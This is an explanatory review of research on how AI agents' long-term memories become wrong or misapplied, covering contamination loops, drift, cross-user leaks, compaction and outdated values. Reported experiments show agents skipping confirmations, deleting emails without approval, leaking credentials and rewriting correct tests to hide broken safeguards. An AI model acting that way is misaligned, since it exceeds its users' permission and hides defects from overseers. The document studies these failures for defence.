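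In 220 runs across five fairly small models, the agent's memory ended up mostly false in 173 runs, mostly true in 39, and in between in only 8. Two runs of the same model began by retrieving seven false records out of eight. One answered correctly at the first step and finished with 7 per cent of its memory false, while the other answered wrongly and finished with 99 per cent false. An average over many copies of an agent would describe hardly any of them, so a developer who runs a hundred office assistants needs to look at each assistant's memory.

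A more capable model did not help. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false. Prior knowledge helped somewhat. When the researchers switched to real facts and every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the least familiar facts and 41 per cent for the most familiar. This offers little protection for an office assistant, because models do not learn details such as a client's invoice address in training.

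The experiment is artificial, though. Its starting point of nine false records in ten is extreme, and few agents answer one question 150 times. The result also depends on how the system searches its memory. In one condition, ranking records by similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random changed the share of memories that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

### Errors from rewriting and from other users

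An agent can also arrive at a false memory without ever making an obvious mistake. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one turns it into "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent suggests wings made with ghost peppers, which are extremely hot. They call this semantic drift and define it, after T rewrites, as

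δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

where M_T is the current memory, K is the true record, E converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

The proposed Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM) framework limits drift by keeping an unalterable log of the original exchanges beside the working memory and correcting the memory against the log every N rewrites. If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, the total after T rewrites can reach T·ε without corrections, but only about N·ε with them. For 200 rewrites with a correction after every ten, the limit is 20 times lower.

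This result follows almost directly from the assumption that a correction removes nearly all of the accumulated error, and Lam and colleagues report no experiment to test it. The drift measure may also miss the changes that matter most. "Never before the fifth" and "before the fifth" have opposite meanings, but their similarity score would probably be high because the wording is nearly the same. The log is still a good idea, because nobody can tell whether a note is wrong without the client's original email.

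Sharing a memory among several people adds another source of error. Suppose the assistant serves the whole firm, and one partner asks it to treat "last year" as the past twelve months. The system stores this instruction, which is correct for that partner, without recording who gave it. The assistant then applies it to everyone and misinterprets a colleague who uses "last year" to mean the calendar year.

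Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of this kind and paired each with up to three later tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o could do when the convention wasn't in its memory. With the convention in shared memory, the result was worse in 60 and 71 per cent of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57 per cent of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. These results show that an agent will readily apply one person's preference to somebody else. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions that could mislead and tasks related to them. On one of the hospital databases, nearly all the failures were plausible wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

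The researchers then added a step that rewrites each interaction before storing it, to remove instructions specific to one user. Contamination fell from 57 to 6 per cent in the Slack workspace, but only from 71 to 33 and from 60 to 41 per cent on the hospital databases. The hospital agent stores code as well as text, so the rewriting step could delete "round to the nearest integer" from the request but leave the rounding in the stored code.

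### Checks at the point of writing

The most direct remedy is to check each fact before it enters memory. Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate prompts the model five times to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports a candidate fact, and stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7. They tested it on candidate facts, exactly half of which were false.

On short synthetic texts, the gate worked almost perfectly. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, 1.2 per cent of stored facts were false, and the gate rejected practically no true ones. Over a run of 100 turns, the proportion of false facts fell below 3 per cent by turn 90, while it stayed at 50 per cent in an agent without the gate. The run shows how much the gate helps, but not whether contamination compounds, because the constant 50 per cent merely reflects the mix of facts supplied. Zhang and Li nevertheless present the run as evidence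 of compounding.

Real conversations were much harder. The numbers of facts below follow from the rates that Zhang and Li report for the same model.

| Test | False facts stored | True facts rejected | False share of stored test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (LoCoMo-Contam) | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 34% |
| Conversations about personal details (MSC-Contam) | 22 of 41 | 3 of 41 | 37% |

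In both tests, the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory for the gate to consult, which made its task easier. Zhang and Li attribute the rejected true facts to the gate's demand for explicit support. In the long conversations, the evidence was often only implied or spread over many turns, as it is for much of what a manager wants an assistant to remember.

The trade-off looks worse at a realistic error rate. If the assistant drafted 1,000 notes, 20 of them false, and the gate performed as it did on the long conversations, it would stop 14 of the false notes and discard about 412 true ones. A developer could instead send low-scoring notes for review or mark them as unconfirmed, so that a failed check would not delete the information.

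A more basic objection is that a model checking its own work repeats its own errors. If the errors were random, repeated queries would cancel them out. But on the synthetic texts, with a more lenient threshold, going from one query to ten lowered the false share only from 6.9 to 5.6 per cent, so the model must make most of the remaining errors consistently. A better checker helps. On the long conversations, Llama-3.3-70B stored 8 of the 50 false facts and rejected 16 of the true ones, an improvement on both counts. In a separate test on simulated online shopping, Wang and colleagues had a different and stronger model, GPT-5.5, vet an agent's new rules, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent.

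Even a strong checker will fail if it checks a note against a memory that is already wrong. In the earlier illustration, nine in ten notes build on older ones and the false share heads for 17 per cent. A check that stops half of all false notes would hold that share just under 2 per cent. If the check stops half of the fresh errors but passes every inherited one, the share settles at about 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case, a gate that admits an answer only if it agrees with the majority of stored records. When most records were false at the start, the gate blocked the corrections, and all five models ended with about 99 per cent of their memory false. The checker has to check each note against a source outside the memory, such as the original email, the calendar, or the client.

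### Finding and removing errors later

Some errors will get past any check, so a long-running agent also needs a way to clean its memory. Xiong and colleagues' method deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and the tasks that used it have scored poorly on average. In the published version of their paper (2026), they describe later task evaluations as free quality labels for stored memory. This is attractive because nobody has to inspect the records.

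However, the method depends on accurate scores. It raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the scores were based on known correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model was the judge, because the model sometimes removed useful records. An office assistant is closer to the second case because it often gets no feedback on how a task turned out.

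Deleting a bad rule also leaves behind the records of everything the agent did under it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose not storing rules at all. Their agent keeps only records of what happened, works out guidance from them when a task needs it, and throws the guidance away afterwards. They compared it with a version that kept its guidance for later use:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
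|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Vetting the rules did not remove the disadvantage. When the researchers gave the agent that discards its guidance a permanent set of rules approved by GPT-5.5, its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 56 to 44 per cent. For the office assistant, this suggests keeping the client's emails and the list of bookings, and working out the client's preferences again before each meeting. This design weakens the loop but does not eliminate it, because a booking made under a false belief remains in the records. The agent also loses reliable rules that would have saved it work.

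The timing of corrections also matters. Chen and colleagues forced 15 of the 150 answers in each run to be true. When those answers came first, 20 per cent of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33 per cent when they were spread evenly, 40 per cent when they came last and 47 per cent when no answers were forced. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same when the experiment was repeated with 220. A manager with ten hours to review an assistant's notes should probably use most of them in the first few weeks.

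Provenance records show where each memory entry came from, when, and for which user. Chen and colleagues found that marking the source of each record did not reliably reduce contamination. Such marks help an agent judge what to trust only if they correlate with truth, and in this experiment the agent's own entries were right about as often as the records it had read. Provenance is more useful to whoever cleans the memory. If the midweek note lists the bookings behind it, and each booking lists the notes the assistant had read at the time, the manager can trace everything that depends on the Friday note and rebuild those entries from the original emails.

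In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace a bad action to a single memory entry by replaying the task. They restore the agent to its state just before the action, neutralise one retrieved entry, and let the task run to the end. They then compare the outcome with that of a run with the entry unchanged, repeating each comparison three times and taking a majority vote. If an assistant sent an invoice to the wrong address, a developer could test each note it had retrieved in the same way, to see which one changes the address when neutralised.

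Replaying every entry before every action would be far too slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the results. They set it to raise false alarms on one in ten harmless entries and tested it on an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The predictor caught 67, 73 and 55 per cent of the harmful entries on three benchmarks. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 53, 56 and 40 per cent. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4 per cent of retrieved entries were harmful, so the predictor would raise roughly four false alarms for each correct one.

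All three benchmarks use entries that an attacker planted, so it is uncertain how well the method would find errors that arose in ordinary use. It may do worse on these because a contaminated memory often holds several versions of the same error, whereas an attacker's entry may be the only one of its kind. If two retrieved notes both give the wrong invoice address, the agent will still use that address when either note is neutralised alone, so the replay will not identify either note as a cause. To catch such errors, a developer would have to neutralise the related entries together, and would need the provenance records to know which ones are related.

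## Accurate memories used in the wrong place

An agent can also do harm with accurate notes. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles email and scheduling for a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's history of heart disease. Later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The search step returns the notes that most resemble the question, which are the first patient's, and the assistant includes her details in its reply to the second patient.

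Everything in the memory was accurate, and each stage worked as intended. The same question would have been harmless in the first week, before the assistant had notes on another diabetic patient. The researchers call this temporal memory contamination: an agent's behaviour becomes less safe as harmless entries accumulate, without any attacker.

Such a violation requires two things. The search step has to return an entry that is relevant to the request but doesn't belong in the reply, and the model then has to use it. If ℓ is the amount of past work in memory, the rate of violations caused by memory is

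q(ℓ) = P(unsuitable entry retrieved) · P(violation | unsuitable entry retrieved)

Either factor can grow with ℓ. In the medical practice, the first grows because each new patient adds notes that resemble other patients' questions.

A summary of accurate records can also be misapplied. In another of the researchers' examples, one employee is due £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and the memory system summarises these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000.

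### Why a plain count over time misleads

As a simple test of the effect, the researchers had an agent work through one mailbox with memory and again without it, and counted its violations. The mailbox came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. A violation was a reply that, for example, leaked private information or made a commitment the agent had no authority to make. The total climbed both with and without memory. As Enron approached collapse, the volume of email surged and its subjects became more sensitive, so the agent had more chances to go wrong in either case, and the rising total alone could not show the effect of memory.

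The agent without memory still committed fewer violations, so memory probably did some harm. But the rising line can't show how much of the increase came from memory rather than the mail, and a running total rises even when an agent fails at a steady rate. If the office assistant's firm merged with another and its mail became more contentious, a manager who relied on the error count might wipe a memory that had done little damage.

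### Frozen memories and fixed probes

To separate the two causes, the researchers kept the requests fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They emptied the agent's memory and replayed the first ℓ interactions of a stream of work.
2. They froze the result as a memory snapshot, a read-only copy.
3. They ran a probe set of 40 test requests against the snapshot. The agent could read its memory but not add to it, so one probe could not influence the next.
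4. They ran each probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
5. They blamed memory for a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched an entry that the search step had returned.
6. They repeated all of this with 200 more interactions in memory.

Changes in the mail can't explain a rise in this rate, because the probes are the same at every checkpoint. The run without memory identifies requests that the model would have mishandled anyway, so the rate excludes them.

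Tracing the unsafe content to a memory entry is necessary because replies vary by chance. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain request 30 per cent of the time, whatever is in its memory. If the request is run once with memory and once without, the agent would fail with memory and pass without it in 21 per cent of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). An evaluator who only compared the two replies would wrongly attribute all of these failures to memory.

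### Which memory designs got worse

The researchers generated two streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One was for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and the other for a university registrar's office whose students had easily confused names, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston. They added real Enron mailboxes and tested eight memory designs.

Designs that search the whole history for similar content generally got worse as the history grew. On the synthetic streams, their rates reached about 0.3 to 0.5 (12 to 20 of the 40 probes). The rate for a design that returns only the most recent entries stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were the same.

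To test whether the rise came from the order of events or the amount stored, the researchers shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one, and rebuilt the memories. The upward trend mostly persisted after both shuffles, so accumulated content seems to be the main cause. The clearest exception was MemTree, which merges related notes into a tree of summaries. Its rate dropped substantially after the one-by-one shuffle.

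The researchers also conclude that designs which often return summaries have higher rates than those which return original text. The evidence is weak, because when they scored each design by the share of retrieved items that were summaries, the four designs with the largest increases scored 0, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.8. Summaries can also protect people by leaving out details. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that summarising substantially reduced how much stored data could be extracted, with a small loss of personalisation.

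### What the slopes say about ordinary use

The researchers picked the 40 probes from harmless requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run, so the probes were not typical. They say that a random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates, but they give no figures. If the pilot used large memories, the selection would also have favoured requests that fail only when memory is large, which would make the curve steeper as well as higher.

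Nobody has measured what share of the office assistant's requests resemble the hard probes, but suppose it is one in fifty and the rest are safe. A rate of 0.4 on the probes would then mean eight violations per 1,000 requests, and the slope would also shrink by a factor of fifty.

Some rise is also inevitable in any design that ever fails because of memory, since the rate is zero by definition when the memory is empty. The difference between designs is more informative. The rate kept climbing in some but levelled off early in the one limited to recent entries.

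With only 40 probes, a rate of 0.4 has a standard error of √(0.4 · 0.6 / 40), or about 0.08, so a move from 0.3 to 0.4 between two checkpoints could easily be noise. The gap between 0.4 for a broad search and 0.15 for a search of recent entries only is probably real, because it is about two and a half times its standard error.

The grading is a bigger problem. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, decided which replies were unsafe. The researchers had 855 pairs of replies checked by hand, and the checkers confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the model had attributed to memory, though they found none that it had missed. The confirmed share was 62 per cent for the medical practice, 67 per cent for Enron and 29 per cent for the registrar's office. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

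They argue that these false alarms raise the whole curve equally and so can't create a trend. But in their own audit, the grader wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5 per cent of those written with it. If false alarms depend on whether an agent has a memory, they may well depend on how large the memory is.

### Agents that follow their own notes

A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no grader. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works on the user's computer with access to files, passwords and the command line. In the researchers' example, a developer asks the agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running. The agent writes it and saves a note on the procedure. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes credentials.

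For each of 20 probes of this kind, the researchers kept the risky note the same and varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated developer work stored around it, using 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. They put unique strings in the credential files, then searched the agent's replies, files and tool logs for those strings.

Leaks became more common with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. Since the risky note was always there, the increase must have come from the second factor in the formula, the chance that the model acts on an unsuitable entry. GPT-5.4 reached a leak rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw, but this gap is uncertain because it is the difference between two leaking probes and six. The curve also stops at 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words, so it covers only the beginning of a long deployment.

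The researchers suggest that safety instructions have less effect in a longer text, and that routine talk of configurations makes handling credentials seem normal. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the added material was always developer work. Adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped to separate them. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe in risky situations. They attribute this to records of completed tasks reinforcing the tendency to act instead of refusing.

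### When one harmless instruction is enough

Some accurate memories cause harm almost immediately. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. In a new session, the agent then received a high-stakes task with a reason to check with the user first, which it could find by looking at the details. The table shows how often the agent went ahead without asking on 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit.

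| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

When the agents wrote notes, they usually turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule, so part of the notes' effect comes from careless writing. But complete transcripts also made every model less cautious. With a transcript, the agent had an accurate record of what the user said and applied it to a situation the user never had in mind.

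Reading the notes would not have shown which were dangerous, so a developer has to test what the agent does with a note. Notes that graders rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the number of harmless sessions in which agents repaired outdated software tests, where the right solution was to change the test. The agents later encountered a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check. The researchers examined whether the agents would rewrite this test too, which would hide the defect.

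| Model | No memory | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 54% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 11% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 7% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

Most of these rows do not follow a straight line. The largest single rise came in the first session for both Sonnet models, and between the first and fifth sessions for Opus 4.7. The rise and fall for Opus 4.8 may be chance, because each figure after the first column is based on only six separately written notes. Since the largest rise can come this early, it may be worth running a separate test in the same week that a user tells an office assistant "no need to ask me", even if the user says it only once.

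Fable 5 was barely affected, which suggests that agents with a memory can avoid the problem. Its rates make it look somewhat better than they should, because a safety filter ended many of its sessions and Liang and colleagues counted those as harmless. They designed every task to fall outside the memory's proper use, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't measure how often agents make this mistake in deployment.

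### Catching an unsuitable entry before the reply

An unsuitable entry can do harm only after it is retrieved from memory, so software can check for one before the model writes anything. The detector in *Remembering More, Risking More* lists the people and attributes in the request and in each retrieved entry, then checks where they overlap and where their contexts differ. In the medical example, the condition matches but the patient doesn't. The detector also uses each entry's age and its similarity to the request. If the risk looks high, the system can drop the suspicious entries, answer without memory, or send the case for verification.

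On requests it had not seen, the detector flagged 97.0 per cent of violations in the medical practice and 98.4 per cent in the registrar's office. It did better overall than detectors built on American health and education privacy rules. But the published scores imply that only about 54 per cent of its alarms in the medical practice and 40 per cent in the registrar's office were correct. The labels also came from the same flawed grading, so the detector may have learned some of the grader's mistakes.

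In ordinary use, a far smaller share of the alarms would be correct. If three in ten of the medical test cases were violations, the detector must have flagged about 36 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, among 1,000 everyday requests of which 20 would go wrong, it would catch 19 and raise about 350 false alarms. Sending all of these to the manager would be unworkable. Dropping the flagged entries is easier, but each false alarm could then remove something the assistant needed.

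### Useful recall against exposure

An agent with no memory would never mix up two patients, but it would also be much less useful. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages on their behalf to recipients such as a landlord or a doctor. Each fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. For example, a model might inappropriately tell a university's financial aid office about a change in someone's blood pressure medication.

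| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked least partly because it included less of everything. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be more careful, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Across models, however, the trade-off is far from fixed, since GPT-5 and Qwen3 included nearly the same share of necessary facts and leaked very different amounts. (GPT-5 also supplied the labels for what was appropriate, which may have helped its score.)

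Mireshghallah and colleagues report that GPT-5's leaks grew from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent of facts as it went from one task to 40. This sounds like an agent getting worse, but the measure counts a fact as leaked if it ever appeared where it shouldn't. It can only go up. If a fact has a constant chance *p* of leaking in each task, the chance that it has leaked after *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each task has a 0.25 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 40 tasks is about 10 per cent, even if the agent does not change. This matters to the person whose facts leak, but it reflects accumulated exposure rather than drift. A separate test is better evidence that memory itself matters. In that test, the necessary facts stayed constant while inappropriate ones were gradually added. GPT-5's leaks rose steadily, but its messages included no more of the necessary facts than before.

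Training can reduce leaks of this kind. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks on the same benchmark, a small model had leaked about 26 per cent of facts without training aimed at the problem and under 5 per cent with it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that use memory well also misuse it more. *BenchPreS* reports that models which follow stored preferences more strongly also apply them more often where they don't belong. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relation between useful recall and misuse across 18 models. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at recalling what it needed. The median failure rate for memories intruding from an unrelated area of life was 53 per cent, but this does not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for requests that made models fail.

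*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) reports that retrieving more memory entries per search made agents more useful but also more vulnerable to planted entries.

Keeping only recent entries would be the wrong remedy for the office assistant, because an invoice in June may depend on an instruction from February. Limiting each search to notes about the client in question is more promising, because it would keep one client's discount out of another's invoice and still find the old instruction. The assistant could still apply "no need to ask me" too widely, since that note is about the manager and comes up for every client.

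Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the probe set should include both requests that need an old memory and requests where the agent might misuse one. If it included only the second kind, an agent with no memories would get a perfect score.

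## Lost, crowded-out and outdated memories

The client's February instruction (invoices to the new finance address, never before the fifth of the month) can fail in three ways by summer, even if the office assistant has stored nothing false:

- Loss: the stored note leaves out the condition about the fifth, so the assistant sends an invoice on the second.
- Crowding: the full note survives, but the memory now holds forty other clients' invoice addresses, and the search step returns some of those instead.
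- Staleness: the client's finance office moves in May and the assistant stores the new address, but the February address is still in memory and the assistant uses it.

Zhu and colleagues call these compression, interference and revision aging, and their AgingBench benchmark measures each one separately. (It also measures the effect of replacing the model that maintains the memory, which is a kind of update.)

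### How AgingBench measures them

A real deployment's log would mix all three problems, and often nobody could say what the agent should have known. AgingBench therefore generates its own histories, called timelines, each a series of dated conversations (sessions) between a user and an assistant. Timelines have 50 sessions (about 122,000 tokens) in the main experiments and 200 sessions (about 444,000 tokens) in the longer ones.

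The software plants remarks in these conversations. In one 200-session timeline, the user mentions in session 1 that their library membership number is 46912. Twelve other people's library numbers come up later, including an uncle's. The user also changes coworking space 40 times but keeps the same nutritionist throughout, as a control. Because the software plants every fact, it can compute the right answer for any point in the timeline.

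The six scenarios include a researcher's assistant, a software developer's assistant and a personal planner. Of the ten memory systems, two search stored text, three keep a compact memory and put all of it in the model's prompt, and five have a model turn conversations into separate notes for later search. In the main experiments, nearly every combination of memory system and model runs through 18 timelines.

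At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers test questions without changing its memory. Each answer is a name or a number, so a fixed rule can score it against the answer key and no language model acts as judge. The benchmark then reports a loss for each mechanism:

- Compression: the share of facts that are no longer in memory at session 50.
- Interference: the drop in accuracy from session 8 to session 50, counting only facts still in memory.
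- Revision: the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value at session 50.

The table shows these losses for seven of the ten systems. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o mini and the second for the much newer GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full history) | 0 / 0 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
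| Self-managed (a notebook the model edits) | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.06 |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary every session) | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.13 |
| Consolidating (latest session plus a summary) | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.04 |
| MemoryOS (searchable notes) | 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| SimpleMem (searchable notes) | 0.08 / 0 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.09 |
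| Mem0 (searchable notes) | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.35 |

No system does best on every measure. Naive RAG keeps the whole history, so it cannot lose a fact, but crowding lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points. Consolidation lost nearly every fact but seldom returned an outdated value. MemoryOS lost no facts but returned an outdated value more than 80 per cent of the time.

These figures compare designs under stress and don't forecast how often an agent will fail in use. The 50-session timelines contain as much competing material as 200 sessions, so each changing fact takes 24 different values. A real client's invoice address, for example, would rarely change that often in 50 conversations. Each timeline has only three such facts, so the revision score for Naive RAG has a standard error of about 0.08. The interference scores for Summarize and Consolidating are also weak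 evidence, because with GPT-4o mini only about one in eight facts was still in memory to be counted.

Most of the models are also small. The questions seem sound, since the stronger GPT-6 Sol answered 99 per cent of them correctly when given the whole history.

### Details that summaries drop

Memories that have to stay short lost the most information. Summarize and Consolidating limit their summaries to 2 per cent of the original word count. Their prompt includes an instruction to preserve every name, number and date, but these evidently don't all fit.

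Zhu and colleagues traced one fact through this process. In session 4, a user mentioned being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40 per cent of the way through the text to 93 per cent. Between sessions 31 and 35, every rewrite exceeded the length limit, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the line about the brand. A notebook edited by GPT-4o mini lost the same fact more abruptly, when a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 50, the agent was naming a roommate's favourite brand as the user's own.

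Details can also disappear within a single long task. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

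The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Two of those had deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75, so the missing instruction was probably the main cause of the deletions. Across three kinds of long conversation, the methods tested kept such instructions only 17 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers copied the instructions into a separate list and attached it to each summary, more than 90 per cent survived.

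Most of the summarising models in that study were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on long programming and research tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often did not measurably change the scores. But one set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

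Salle and colleagues write that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but its rules exist only in the conversation. In real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make it less accurate. For capable models, lost rules may be the bigger danger, and a developer who watches only task scores would not notice the loss.

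### The right entry among similar ones

Crowding can ruin an answer even when the memory is complete. In AgingBench, each search by Naive RAG returns only a limited number of passages. The more often other people's library numbers come up, the less likely the user's own number is to be among them. The agent rarely says that it doesn't know, and increasingly gives somebody else's value, so its replies don't reveal the problem. (The test prompt asks for only a name or number, which discourages it from admitting ignorance.)

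*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) isolates crowding by keeping the evidence for each question fixed and adding only irrelevant sessions. HippoRAG, one of the memory systems tested, lost 16 to 20 percentage points of reliability. Its successor, HippoRAG 2, lost a similar 20 to 30 points to interference in AgingBench.

Crowding depends on how much similar material the memory holds, not on how old the memory is. An office assistant that takes on forty clients in a month could have trouble straight away, while one with three clients might never have any.

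### Old values that outlive their replacement

Storing a correction doesn't remove the value it corrects, so a search for "the client's invoice address" matches the old note about as well as the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated value first 53 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

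Sorting the top results by date put the current value first 92.5 per cent of the time but did not reliably improve the answers. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model, which was given the results without their dates, fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A second model improved by only 7 percentage points.

Murshed tested whether leftover old values were responsible by comparing two memories that returned the same first result for every question, one of which also returned old versions further down the list. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 33 per cent of questions correctly with that memory and 98 per cent with the other. When each entry included its year, the model scored 98 per cent with both. In a separate test, sorting the list lowered the score by 23 points, but sorting it in the reverse order raised the score by 14, so without dates the model probably took the last entry to be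 the newest.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found that one outdated value in memory can cause wrong answers even when the model has a clear rule for choosing. They numbered the statements in memory and told the models that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when given the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements, their accuracy fell to 45 and 88 per cent respectively. Some of this drop may come from the models' general knowledge, because the old values were often true and the updates were invented, such as one that made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Models have no such knowledge of a client's address, so an old address might mislead them less.

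Dates on memories help only if they are correct. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry and an outdated note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note, but followed it every time in the hardest condition, where the note looked more recent than the calendar entry. Dating the note one day later than the entry was enough to produce most of the effect. This could be a problem for systems that rewrite their memories. If a system stamps each rewritten note with the current date, an address saved in February may look newer than one saved in May.

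Overwriting the old value avoids the conflict, but the software has to detect that two notes concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a method that matched full names put the current value first 97 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent of the time when later notes used short forms, such as a surname alone. Another option is to keep old values and mark them as invalid, which works only if the search step uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory product, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search did not use the marks. Using them raised the share of questions for which the current value came first from 35 to 83 per cent.

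Marking also preserves the history, which is needed for some questions, such as how many times a client has moved a deadline. After 30 changes, GPT-6 Luna answered only 6 per cent of such questions in AgingBench correctly, even with the full history in its prompt, although it still gave the current value 83 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured form and updating it at each change. For the office assistant, this could be a table of deadlines with a running count of changes to each.

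### Which stage failed

Loss, crowding and staleness need different repairs. To find out which part of the memory system is at fault, AgingBench asks the same questions under three conditions:

1. Own memory: the agent works as deployed.
2. Perfect retrieval: the agent keeps the memory it wrote, but every search returns all the stored entries that contain the right answer or a competing one.
3. Perfect context: the agent receives the original remarks from the conversations, so its own notes and searches no longer matter.

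The competing entries stay in and nothing marks them as wrong, so the agent still has to tell the user's library number from the uncle's. Suppose the office assistant answers 55 per cent of questions correctly with its own memory, 80 per cent with perfect retrieval and 95 per cent with perfect context. Its errors then divide up as follows:

retrieval error = 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25

writing error = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

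use error = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

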